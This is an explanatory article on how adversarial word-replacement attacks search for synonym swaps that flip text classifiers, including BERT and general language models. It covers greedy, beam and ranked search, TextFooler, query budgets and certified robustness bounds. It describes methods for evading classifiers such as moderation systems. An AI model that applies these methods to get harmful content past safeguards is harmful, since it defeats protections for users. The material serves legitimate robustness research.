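# Gradient-based, sampling-based and enumeration-based search for adversarial word replacements

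## What is being searched for, and what can the attacker see?

An adversarial word replacement is a swap of one or more words in a text, usually for near-synonyms, that makes a text classifier give the wrong answer although a human reader would still judge the text as before. Text classifiers sort writing into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, spam and ordinary mail, or abusive and harmless comments. An attacker could use such a swap to get an abusive comment past a moderation system. Developers also look for these swaps, to learn how easily a model breaks before they deploy it and to add the misclassified texts to its training data.

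*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of the same name, gives an example of a single-word replacement. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

The *target model* (many papers say "victim model") is the classifier under attack. A *query* is one text sent to it and the answer it returns. The target can be a dedicated classifier or a general language model that can classify text as well as write it. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked BERT and two older kinds of network, as well as the general language models LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a version of GPT-4o.

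### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide an attack into a goal, a source of changes, a set of constraints and a search method. The goal defines what counts as success, which is usually any wrong class but sometimes a particular one. With only two classes, these goals are the same. The source of changes supplies *candidates*, which are words that may replace a given word in the text. A *constraint* is an automatic test that a changed text must pass, such as a minimum similarity in meaning. The search method determines which of the texts that pass go to the target model, and in what order.

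These parts combine fairly freely. Many of the sixteen published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their library differ from one another in only one or two components. TextFooler, for instance, takes its candidates from the same source as an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues but searches them quite differently. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complained in *Searching for a Search Method* that researchers who propose a new search often change the candidates or constraints at the same time, so nobody can tell which change raised the success rate.

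Four sources supply most of the candidates:

- WordNet, a lexical database of English, gives dictionary synonyms, though it has none for many words and cannot tell in which sense the text uses a word.
- HowNet labels over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 minimal units of meaning, called sememes, and words with matching labels become candidates for one another.
- Counter-fitted embeddings are word vectors (an *embedding* is the vector by which a model represents a word) that someone has adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" lie apart, which makes a word's nearest neighbours usable as candidates.
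- A masked language model fills in blanks, so the attacker hides a word and takes the model's top guesses, which suit the context but may change the meaning.

One example shows how much the lists differ. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) looked up replacements for "pie" in a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish. WordNet gave none. Embeddings filtered by a language model gave a handful, including "tart", "cake" and "shoemaker". HowNet gave more than sixty, including "cheese", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues argue that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but "ham" for "pie" suggests that 2,000 labels are too coarse for that, and that HowNet often returns things of the same kind rather than synonyms.

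Constraints are there to remove the worst of this. Some apply to single words and shorten the list before the search begins: the candidate must be the same part of speech, say, or its embedding must be close enough to that of the original word. Others apply to the whole changed text. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, can compare the text before and after, and many attackers also cap the *perturbation rate*, the share of a text's words that they replace. All of these tests run on the attacker's own machine, so none costs a query. Yoo and colleagues write the outcome as a set. If *C*₁ to *C*ₘ are the constraints, the *candidate space* of a text *x* is

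*S*(*x*) = { *x*′ : allowed replacements turn *x* into *x*′, and *x*′ passes *C*₁, …, *C*ₘ },

and the search has to find a member of *S*(*x*) that the target model misclassifies. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked texts, correctly classified at first, for which it finds one.

The automatic tests only approximate the judgment of the human reader in the definition. Zang and colleagues give the example of changing "she" to "he" to mislead a gender classifier, which changes the correct answer along with the model's and so reveals no flaw in the model. Subtler cases are common. When Zang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label short film reviews, the crowdworkers' labels matched the original for 90% of untouched texts but for only 65.5% to 74.5% of successfully attacked ones, depending on the attack and the target. More recent attacks have not closed the gap. Guo and colleagues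 had ten volunteers label reviews changed by five label-flipping attacks, and the volunteers recovered the original sentiment for 63% to 70% of the short reviews and 64% to 91% of the long ones. A reported success rate is therefore best read as the rate at which a search finds texts that pass the constraints and change the model's output, including some texts whose meaning has also changed.

### Counting the candidate space

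Suppose that each of the *W* words in a text has *T* candidates. For every word the attacker has *T* + 1 options, namely the candidates and the original word. The choices are independent, so the options multiply, and there are (*T* + 1)^*W* combinations in all. One of them keeps every original word and is no change at all. That leaves the count that Yoo and colleagues give:

(*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 changed texts.

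In real texts, the number of candidates varies from word to word. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives each word its own candidate set, possibly empty, from which the attacker picks at most one replacement. With *n*₁ candidates for the first word, *n*₂ for the second and so on, the number of possible altered texts is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)…(*n*_*W* + 1) − 1, where a word without candidates contributes a factor of 1. For a given total number of candidates, this product is largest when they are spread evenly over the words, so putting the average number of candidates into the simple formula gives an upper bound.

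Zang and colleagues measured the average text lengths in three standard datasets and the average number of candidates per word, which was about 3 for embeddings filtered by a language model and 11 to 14 for HowNet. The counts below are estimates based on these averages, with the number of candidates rounded to a whole number.

| Dataset | Average words | Changed texts, 3 candidates per word | Changed texts, HowNet |
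|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs; one sentence is changed) | 8 | 65,535 | about 1.5 × 10⁹ (13 per word) |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 17 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ (11 per word) |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 234 | about 8 × 10¹⁴⁰ | about 1.6 × 10²⁷⁵ (14 per word) |

At a thousand queries per second, trying every combination of replacements would take about a minute for the eight-word sentence with three candidates per word, and more than six months for the seventeen-word review. No computer could finish the search for the long review.

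These are ceilings, and constraints can bring the true number down a long way. Zang and colleagues replaced only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and threw out any text with more than 25% of its words changed. On a seventeen-word review that cap allows at most four replacements. With three candidates per word, the number of texts with one to four replacements is

17·3 + 136·3² + 680·3³ + 2380·3⁴ = 212,415,

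where 17, 136, 680 and 2380 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two, three or four words out of seventeen. That is about one eighty-thousandth of the uncapped figure.

A strict similarity threshold shrinks the search space further. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) examines a common setting in which a candidate's counter-fitted embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word's (cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1). In that vocabulary of 65,713 words, the average word has 0.72 qualifying neighbours. Words with at least one have 2.63 on average, before the part-of-speech test and the comparison of whole texts remove more. A short text might then have three replaceable words with three candidates each, which makes 4³ − 1 = 63 changed texts. Exhaustive search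 can therefore be feasible for short texts under strict constraints. The common claim that the space is far too large for it holds for long texts with many candidates per word.

The *query budget* is the largest number of queries allowed per attacked text. Commercial services charge for queries, and Guo and colleagues add that sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. They tested budgets of 50, 100 and 150 queries for short film reviews, which averaged 20 words in their data, and 400, 700 and 1,000 for IMDB reviews. They based these budgets on TextFooler, which needed 110 queries on average for the short reviews and 733 for the long ones. Even a thousand queries cover only a tiny fraction of a search space of up to 10¹⁴⁰ texts, so the attacker depends on each answer to help decide where to look next.

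### What an answer tells the attacker

How useful an answer is depends on the attacker's access to the target model. *Adversarial Examples in NLP* (Singh, 2019), a tutorial at the NAACL 2019 computational linguistics conference, distinguished three levels of access.

An attacker with *full access*, usually called "white-box" access, has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error would change if each number in its input shifted slightly. One gradient covers every word of the text at once, so the attacker can use it to construct a changed text directly.

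With *score access* ("soft-label black-box"), the attacker sees the probability that the model assigns to each class but not the model's weights. The attacker has to change the text first and then check whether the change moved the model in the right direction. Yoo and colleagues measure progress with score(*x*′) = 1 − *F*_y(*x*′), where *F*_y(*x*′) is the probability that the model gives to the correct class *y* for the changed text *x*′. A replacement that lowers this probability from 99% to 80% doesn't flip the label, but the attacker learns that it helps. Many attacks at this level begin with a *word importance ranking*, which orders the text's words by how much each affects the score, so that the attacker can target the most influential words first.

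With *label-only access* ("hard-label black-box"), the attacker sees only the predicted class. If a changed text lowers the model's confidence in the original class from 99% to 80%, the attacker can't tell, because the output stays the same until a changed text flips the label.

This division is still in use. Guo and colleagues also distinguish soft-label from hard-label attacks, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, keep the white-box class as well and add a situation in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target while preparing the attack. The attacker then searches using a *surrogate model*, a model under the attacker's control that stands in for the target, and hopes that texts that fool the surrogate will also fool the target.

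Liu and colleagues call full access impractical in most real settings, though valuable for internal testing. That seems right for a commercial service, but it is less convincing for a classifier whose weights anyone can download, where full access is normal. Guo and colleagues claim that most real-world services return no confidence scores, which would make label-only access typical for an outsider. The claim is plausible, but they offer no survey of services to support it.

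An attacker who has the model's weights can also compute its probabilities and labels. That attacker can therefore use any kind of search, and may still choose one that ignores the gradient.

### Three ways to search

Singh sorted the search methods into three families and gave the steps of each.

In **gradient-based search**, the attacker computes the gradient for the current text and takes a step in the direction it gives, in the continuous embedding space. The step almost always ends at a point that corresponds to no word, so the attacker finds the nearest word and repeats the procedure if the label has not flipped.

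**Sampling** generates variants close to the current text, selects the promising ones, and generates further variants from them. Singh lists genetic algorithms as one option. In these, the attacker maintains a population of changed texts, combines pairs of the better ones, and makes further random changes to the offspring.

**Enumeration**, which Singh also calls trial and error, is the simplest of the three. The attacker makes some changed texts and tests whether they work, perhaps picking the best one.

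The distinctions between these kinds of search are not sharp. Beam search, for example, keeps the *b* best texts found so far, extends each by one more change, and keeps the best *b* of the results. With *b* = 1 it becomes greedy search, which always takes the best single change available. Singh lists beam search as an option under both gradient-based search and sampling. It suits either because it only determines which texts to keep, not how to generate new ones. Singh's steps for sampling are also too broad to identify a single method, since generating nearby texts and keeping the good ones also describes a greedy search that goes through a synonym list in order, with no random choices.

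A firmer rule is to classify a method by whether the candidates it tries come from a gradient, a random draw or a list. Greedy and beam search over listed candidates then count as enumeration, and so does TextFooler, which ranks the words by importance and goes through each word's list in that order. HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, is gradient-based even though it uses a beam, because it uses a gradient to find candidate replacements. Genetic algorithms count as sampling because random draws determine which words change and which texts are combined, although most start from a fixed synonym list. One hybrid attack that Yoo and colleagues tested uses a gradient only to rank the words and then tries listed candidates for each, so it counts as enumeration even though it needs full access to the model.

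### A six-word example

A classifier small enough to work through by hand makes these differences concrete. Take the review "A great film with fine acting" and a model that adds up a score for each word. It labels the review positive unless the sum falls below zero. Three of the words have two candidates each:

| Original word | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| great (1.0) | good (0.7) | grand (0.2) |
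| film (0) | movie (0) | picture (−0.2) |
| fine (0.6) | decent (0.3) | okay (−0.1) |

The other words score 0 and have no candidates. The original review scores 1.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6, which is clearly positive. The attacker has 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 changed texts to choose from.

In case A the scores simply add. In case B two pairs of words have an extra effect when they occur together: "good" with "decent" subtracts a further 1.1, and "grand" with "okay" adds 0.5. Interactions like these are what one should expect of a real language model, in which the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. The sums below are for reviews that keep the word "film":

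| | fine | decent | okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **great** | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| **good** | 1.3 | A: 1.0; B: −0.1 | 0.6 |
| **grand** | 0.8 | 0.5 | A: 0.1; B: 0.6 |

"Movie" leaves all of these sums unchanged, and "picture" lowers each by 0.2. In case A, "A grand picture with okay acting" is the only one of the 26 texts that flips the label. It scores −0.1 and needs all three replacements. In case B that text scores 0.4 and stays positive, but three others flip. All three contain "good" and "decent", and they differ only in whether the noun is "film", "movie" or "picture". "A good film with decent acting" changes the fewest words, two of six. A 25% cap on the perturbation rate would rule out all of these texts, so the attack would fail in both cases.

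The same levels of access apply to this example. With full access, the attacker can inspect the word scores and the pair effects. With score access, each query returns the sum, which stands in for a probability, and with label-only access it returns "positive" or "negative". Suppose the attacker tries the six texts that differ from the original by a single word. With label-only access, all six queries return "positive". With score access, they return 1.3 for "good", 0.8 for "grand", 1.6 for "movie", 1.4 for "picture", 1.3 for "decent" and 0.9 for "okay", so "grand" and "okay" look like the most promising replacements. These sums are the same in case A and case B, because pair effects appear only when at least two words are replaced. In case A, "grand" and "okay" are part of the answer, but in case B neither word occurs in any text that flips the label.

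## When can every allowed replacement be tried?

In plain trial and error, the attacker works through a list of changed texts prepared in advance. The model's answers don't affect which text comes next, so label-only access is enough, and the search takes at most one query per text.

### Two early fixed lists

Two of the examples that Singh gives for enumeration go beyond word replacement: one used misspelled words, the other reworded sentences.

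In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) attacked systems that translate into English. They built a table of errors that people had made in French, German and Czech, taken from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing. They then replaced every word that had an entry, about 40% of the words in the German test set, choosing at random when the table listed several errors. They also made artificial noise, for instance by swapping two neighbouring letters in each word or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

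On clean German text, the translation toolkit Nematus scored 34.2 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. Human errors lowered the score to 10.7, letter swaps to 3.4 and keyboard typos to 0.6. The other systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested also lost more than half their score under every kind of noise. Belinkov and Bisk changed every eligible word in a single step, which Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) call an "all at once" search in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. They did not look for the worst version of each sentence, so their figures show typical damage, and a search for the worst version could lower the scores further.

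A model that handles one list of replacements can still fail on another. After training on scrambled letters and keyboard typos, a French translation model scored 38 to 39 BLEU on those kinds of noise but only 18.7 on human errors, compared with 17.4 without that training. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found a larger benefit on human errors, with training on artificial noise recovering 20% (Czech) to 50% (German) of the lost BLEU score.

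Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, wanted changed texts that keep their meaning. They translated a sentence into French and Portuguese and back again, which yields many paraphrases, and scored each paraphrase *x*′ of a sentence *x* by

*S*(*x*, *x*′) = min(1, *P*(*x*′|*x*) / *P*(*x*|*x*)),

where *P*(*x*′|*x*) is the probability that the round trip turns *x* into *x*′. Dividing by *P*(*x*|*x*) makes scores comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them. They sent paraphrases to the target until the prediction changed or the score fell below a threshold, which they had set with the help of crowdworkers.

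They tried this on 100 film-review sentences that a sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. In 26% of 300 comparisons, the best-scoring paraphrase flipped the label and other people judged its meaning unchanged. Crowdworkers who wrote their own changes, with ten attempts each, succeeded in 25%. When crowdworkers instead picked the closest of the five best-scoring paraphrases, the success rate was 33%, so the automatic score ranked some usable paraphrases high but not first.

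Ribeiro and colleagues then turned successful paraphrases into search-and-replace rules. They wrote the difference between each paraphrase and its original as a rule, dropped rules that changed the meaning in more than 10% of cases, and chose a small set that together flipped predictions on as many different texts as possible. Replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%. Twenty-six people with graduate-level training in the field wrote their own rules, which flipped 3.3%, while the automatic rules they accepted flipped 10.9%. Human review still mattered, because these people accepted about 17 of 20 automatic rules for sentiment but fewer than 9 of 20 for a system that answers questions about pictures.

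### Trying every combination

When every text on a partial list of candidates fails, a text that isn't on the list might still work. *Full enumeration* sends every text in the candidate space to the target, so the attacker either finds one that flips the label or proves that none exists in that space. A gradient-based or sampling-based search can also find such a text, but its failure doesn't prove that none exists. Full enumeration needs only the target's labels, provided that the target always gives the same answer to the same text.

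In the six-word example, full enumeration takes at most 26 queries: 6 texts with one replacement, 12 with two and 8 with three. Suppose the attacker sends them in that order, following the table's order for words and candidates. In case B, "A good film with decent acting" flips the label on the eleventh query. In case A, the only text that flips the label comes last, so an attacker who stopped after 25 queries would wrongly conclude that the review was safe. Under the 25% cap on the perturbation rate, six queries are enough to prove that no attack can succeed.

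With *T* candidates for each of *W* replaceable words, a budget of *N* queries covers every combination as long as (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 ≤ *N*, or

*W* ≤ log(*N* + 1) / log(*T* + 1).

The table shows the largest number of replaceable words this allows. The times assume a thousand queries per second.

| Candidates per word | 1,000 queries (1 second) | 1 million queries (17 minutes) | 1 billion queries (12 days) |
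|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 words | 19 words | 29 words |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

With three candidates per word, a thousand times as many queries buy only five more words. Faster hardware therefore does little for long texts.

Capping the number of replacements helps much more. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) enumerated all allowed changes to short film reviews in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, replacing words with synonyms from a paraphrase database. A review in their test set had at most 49 candidate texts with one replacement allowed, 674 with up to two and 5,136 with up to three. For keyboard typos, which can affect almost any letter, the maximums were 206, 21,116 and 1,436,026. Enumeration became impractical at four typos or six synonyms.

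These complete results let Huang and colleagues check how much a cheaper search misses. They ran the gradient-based attack HotFlip on small convolutional networks, an older type of text classifier, and compared it with full enumeration for up to three changes. The figures are the percentages of reviews that the model still classified correctly:

| Training | Synonyms: no attack | HotFlip | All combinations | Typos: no attack | HotFlip | All combinations |
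|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random changes | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| With HotFlip's changes | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |

HotFlip worked well for synonyms. On the normally trained model, it caused a drop of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 15 for full enumeration. But it missed some easy cases, such as a review whose classification changed from positive to negative when "gives" replaced "provides". For typos, it caused a drop of 43 points on the normally trained model, compared with 69.5 for full enumeration. On the model trained against HotFlip, it caused a drop of only about 4 points, compared with 53. That model looked robust because it had learned to withstand HotFlip's search in particular. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the candidate space is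 large, and weaker still when the developer trained the model against the same attack.

### Covering all combinations without trying them

Someone with full access to the model can sometimes prove, without sending it any combination of replacements, that none will work. *Interval bound propagation*, a method from image classification, computes a range that must contain the model's output for every text in the candidate space. Huang and colleagues adapted it to text in 2019, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) did so the same year.

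Jia and colleagues begin with the embeddings. For each position *j* in these vectors, they take the smallest and largest value among the original word and its candidates:

ℓ_*j* = min φ_*j*(*w*), *u*_*j* = max φ_*j*(*w*),

where φ_*j*(*w*) is the *j*-th number in the embedding of word *w*. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed words. The ranges then pass through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 1 and 3 and *b* between 0 and 4. Its smallest possible value is 2·1 − 4 = −2 and its largest is 2·3 − 0 = 6. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 6. At the end, each class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no combination can flip the label, and the method *certifies* the text.

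The amount of computation does not depend on the number of combinations. Huang and colleagues needed two passes through the network per text, one for the lower ends of the ranges and one for the upper ends. In Jia and colleagues' data, the median IMDB review had 10³¹ changed versions, yet certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds. A genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours, and when such an attack fails, an adversarial version may still exist.

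The method requires a candidate space fixed in advance. The earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues looked up neighbours again after each replacement, so one change could allow or forbid another, and a word could drift from its original meaning over several steps. Jia and colleagues therefore defined all candidates relative to the original text and let each word change only once.

Jia and colleagues couldn't check their bounds by enumeration because there were too many combinations. Instead, they found a lower and an upper limit for the share of reviews that a model classifies correctly under every allowed replacement. The lower limit is the certified share, and the upper limit is the share that survives the genetic attack. For a normally trained convolutional network, the limits were 0.1% and 7.9%. For one also trained on randomly changed texts, they were 0.3% and 35.2%, too far apart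 to tell whether the model was fragile or the bounds were poor.

When the network was trained both to classify correctly and to keep its worst-case bound low, the range narrowed to between 74.2% and 75.0%. This training also lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long.

Huang and colleagues could compare their bounds with full enumeration. On a model trained in a similar way, the bounds certified about as many reviews as enumeration did. That model kept 76.5% accuracy under all combinations of up to three synonyms, only slightly more than the 74.6% of the model trained against HotFlip. Its accuracy on unchanged reviews was lower (81.7% against 85.0%). The gain was far larger for typos, where accuracy was 73.1% against 25.8%. The case for this kind of training is much stronger when the candidate space is large.

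### Why a robust text can fail certification

Huang and colleagues' bounds failed to certify most texts on models without the special training, although enumeration showed that many of those texts were robust. Certification fails whenever the computed range includes a wrong answer, even if no allowed text produces that answer.

The six-word example shows how this happens. In case A, the lowest word scores are 0.2 for "grand", −0.2 for "picture" and −0.1 for "okay". Interval bounds add these up to −0.1, which is the score of the worst text. If "good" and "decent" together subtracted 0.5 instead of 1.1 in case B, the lowest-scoring changed text would score 0.3, so the review would be robust. The interval method would still add the lowest sum of word scores, −0.1, to the lowest pair effect, −0.5, and give a lower bound of −0.6. That bound combines the low score of "grand" with a penalty that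 applies only to "good", though only one of these words can fill that position in the text.

In a real network the same loss occurs at every layer, because the method treats numbers that depend on one another as if they could vary independently. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the example of a small network, unrelated to text, whose output can range from −33.0 to 18.89 but whose interval bounds are −56 to 32.

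The box around the embeddings also adds slack, because most points in it correspond to no word. Jia and colleagues trained an extra layer that moves the embeddings before they draw the box, so that the words fill it better. Without that layer, no convolutional network they trained got above 52.2% certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues wanted to allow only three changes, but a box lets every word change at once. They represented each text with a single replacement as a point, moved each point three times as far from the original, and bounded the region between the results. Every text with up to three replacements lies in that region. Switching to counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms close together, shrank the region and raised the number of certified reviews by up to 33.2%.

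Network depth is the harder obstacle. Both groups worked with small networks, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. Other kinds of certification don't depend on the network's structure, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes one that applies to any model. Such methods can lower ordinary accuracy, however. In the 2022 comparison that included BERT, one called SAFER reduced it from 96% to 82% in exchange for some added robustness.

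Interval bounds are the fastest and loosest of the main methods, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which deals with data transmission. Slower methods such as DeepPoly and α-CROWN give tighter bounds by keeping track of how a neuron's output depends on its input. For text, *S-GBT* (2026) still pursues Jia and colleagues' goal of a guarantee over all combinations of synonyms. But *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says verification is at a very early stage for transformers, the type of network used in BERT and today's large language models.

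## How can the list of trials be cut down?

An attacker who can see the model's scores can discard most combinations after testing a few texts. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, so no known method always finds it in a manageable time as texts get longer. Greedy search, beam search and word importance ranking therefore take shortcuts that need far fewer queries but may miss the best set.

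### Greedy search and beam search

In *greedy search*, the attacker tries every candidate for every word, one replacement at a time, and keeps the change that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. The attacker then repeats this with the remaining words of the changed text until the label flips or no words remain. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, each word can change only once.

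With *W* replaceable words and *T* candidates for each, the first round takes *WT* queries. One word is then settled, so the second round takes (*W* − 1)*T*, and so on down to *T*. The total is

*T*(*W* + (*W* − 1) + … + 1) = *TW*(*W* + 1)/2.

For long texts the squared term dominates, so the maximum number of queries grows like *W*²*T*, and a text twice as long needs up to about four times as many. An attack that succeeds after a small number of replacements, *k*, takes about *kWT* queries.

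In case A of the six-word example, the first round gives the six scores listed earlier, and "grand" has the lowest, 0.8. The second round keeps "grand" and tries the four candidates for "film" and "fine". "Okay" lowers the score the most, to 0.1, compared with 0.8 for "movie", 0.6 for "picture" and 0.5 for "decent". In the third round, "movie" leaves the score at 0.1 and "picture" lowers it to −0.1, which flips the label on the twelfth query. The formula also gives 2·3·4/2 = 12 queries.

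In case B, the first round is the same, so greedy search again takes "grand". It then can't reach "good", because both words are replacements for "great". The second round gives 0.5 for "decent" and 0.6 for "okay", which now carries the penalty of 0.5 for occurring with "grand". The attacker keeps "decent", adds "picture" in the third round and ends at 0.3 with the review still positive, having missed all three texts that flip the label.

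Beam search guards against this by keeping the *b* best texts after each round. The first round still takes *WT* queries. Each later round can take up to *b* times as many as in greedy search, so the maximum is

*WT* + *bTW*(*W* − 1)/2,

which grows like *bW*²*T*. With *b* = 3 in case B, the attacker keeps the texts with "grand" (0.8) and "okay" (0.9), plus one of the two tied at 1.3, "good" or "decent". Either of these leads to "good" with "decent" in the second round, at −0.1. The label flips by the sixteenth query at the latest, provided that the attacker never sends the same text twice. A beam of width 2 fails, because it keeps only "grand" and "okay", which are both dead ends. An attacker has no way of knowing beforehand which width will be enough.

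### Ranking the words first

Full enumeration found "good" with "decent" on its eleventh query, so beam search saves nothing in a space of 26 texts. In longer texts the savings are enormous, but the squared term soon makes greedy search expensive too. Word importance ranking removes it, because the attacker fixes the order of the words once, at the start, and then keeps the best candidate for each in turn. Ranking takes one query per word and the replacements take at most *T* per word, which adds up to

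*W* + *WT* = *W*(*T* + 1),

so the cost grows like *WT*, in proportion to the length of the text. When Yoo and colleagues plotted queries against text length, they found this straight-line growth for ranked search and quadratic growth for greedy and beam search.

The table gives the maximum number of queries for texts with three candidates per word.

| Search | Maximum | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
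| Full enumeration | (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| Beam search, *b* = 8 | *WT* + *bTW*(*W* − 1)/2 | 4,620 | 478,200 |
| Greedy search | *TW*(*W* + 1)/2 | 630 | 60,300 |
| Greedy search with ranking | *W*(*T* + 1) | 80 | 800 |

The simplest way to rank words is to delete each one and see how far the probability of the correct class falls. In the six-word example, the score drops by 1.0 without "great", by 0.6 without "fine" and not at all without "film". Those three deletions are enough because the other words have no candidates. In case A, the attacker then tries "good" and "grand" and keeps "grand", then tries "decent" and "okay" and keeps "okay". Finally, it tries "movie" and "picture", and "picture" flips the label on the ninth query. Deleting all six words would have brought the total to twelve queries, as many as greedy search. In case B, the ranking is the same, and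 the attack fails at the same point as greedy search, with a score of 0.3, after nine queries.

Deletion shortens the text and can leave it ungrammatical. Replacing each word with an *unknown-word token*, the marker a model uses for words outside its vocabulary, keeps the other words in their positions. Both methods measure how much the present word contributes, which is only a rough guide to what a replacement could achieve. For example, "film" has an importance of zero, but case A can't be won without replacing it. A word on which the model relies heavily may also have no usable candidate.

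PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", takes the candidates into account. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* and tested it on convolutional and recurrent networks. As Yoo and colleagues describe the method, a word's score is the change when an unknown-word token replaces it, multiplied by the largest change that any of its candidates achieves. A word without an effective candidate drops to the bottom. If the unknown-word token scores 0 in the six-word example, "great" gets 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, "fine" gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and "film" gets 0 × 0.2 = 0, so the attacker still overlooks "picture".

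PWWS also needs more queries at the start, because the attacker has to query every candidate for every word before making any replacement. The total number of queries still grows like *WT*, but an easy text, which needs only one replacement, takes almost as many as a hard one. An attacker with full access can rank the words by gradient and avoid the separate query for each word.

### TextFooler

Most later attacks of this kind follow the pattern of TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented as a simple baseline. It works as follows:

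1. Delete each word in turn and record the fall in the correct class's probability. If the deletion itself flips the label, add the rise in the new class's probability.
2. Sort the words by this score and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the highest-ranked word left, take up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and keep those that are the same part of speech.
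4. Put each of these candidates into the text. Discard the ones that a sentence encoder places too far from the original meaning, and send the others to the target.
5. If any candidate flips the label, return the one whose text is most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the model's confidence the most, if any does, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

Step 4 is ambiguous because Jin and colleagues write that the encoder compares each new text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version changed so far. The second reading would let the meaning drift a little with every replacement.

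Their results against BERT, from 2019, show the proportional growth in practice:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before and after (%) | Words replaced (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
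| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

The attack took between 5 and 8.3 queries per word, with the lower figures for longer texts. This is far below the 51 per word that 50 candidates would allow, because the constraints remove many candidates and the attack usually stops long before the end of the ranking.

Constraints can also make a search longer. Without the sentence encoder, the IMDB attack needed 884 queries instead of 1,134 and replaced 4.0% of the words instead of 6.1%. The encoder had been removing effective candidates, so the attacker had to try replacing more words. The replacements it allows vary in quality. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the attack without the encoder replaced "expressive" with "diction". With the encoder it chose "affective", which at least keeps the part of speech.

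To test whether the ranking matters, Jin and colleagues attacked words in random order while holding the share of replaced words fixed. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on short reviews, compared with 11.5% with the ranking, and to 80.8% on AG News, compared with 12.5%. These gaps are less decisive than they look because they depend heavily on the fixed share. An attacker who starts with unimportant words uses up the allowance on replacements that have little effect.

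### When is greedy search provably good?

Whether words interact, as they do in case B but not in case A, decides whether greedy search comes with a guarantee. Lei and colleagues consider an attacker who may replace at most *m* words and wants to raise the model's score for a chosen wrong class. For a set *S* of words, let *f*(*S*) be the highest such score that the attacker can reach by replacing only words in *S*. Allowing more words can never lower *f*, since the attacker is free to leave them alone. The function is *submodular* if, whenever a set *X* lies inside a larger set *Y* and the word *i* is in neither,

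*f*(*X* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*Y*).

Adding words to the set has diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from adding a given word is never larger after other words have been added than it would have been before.

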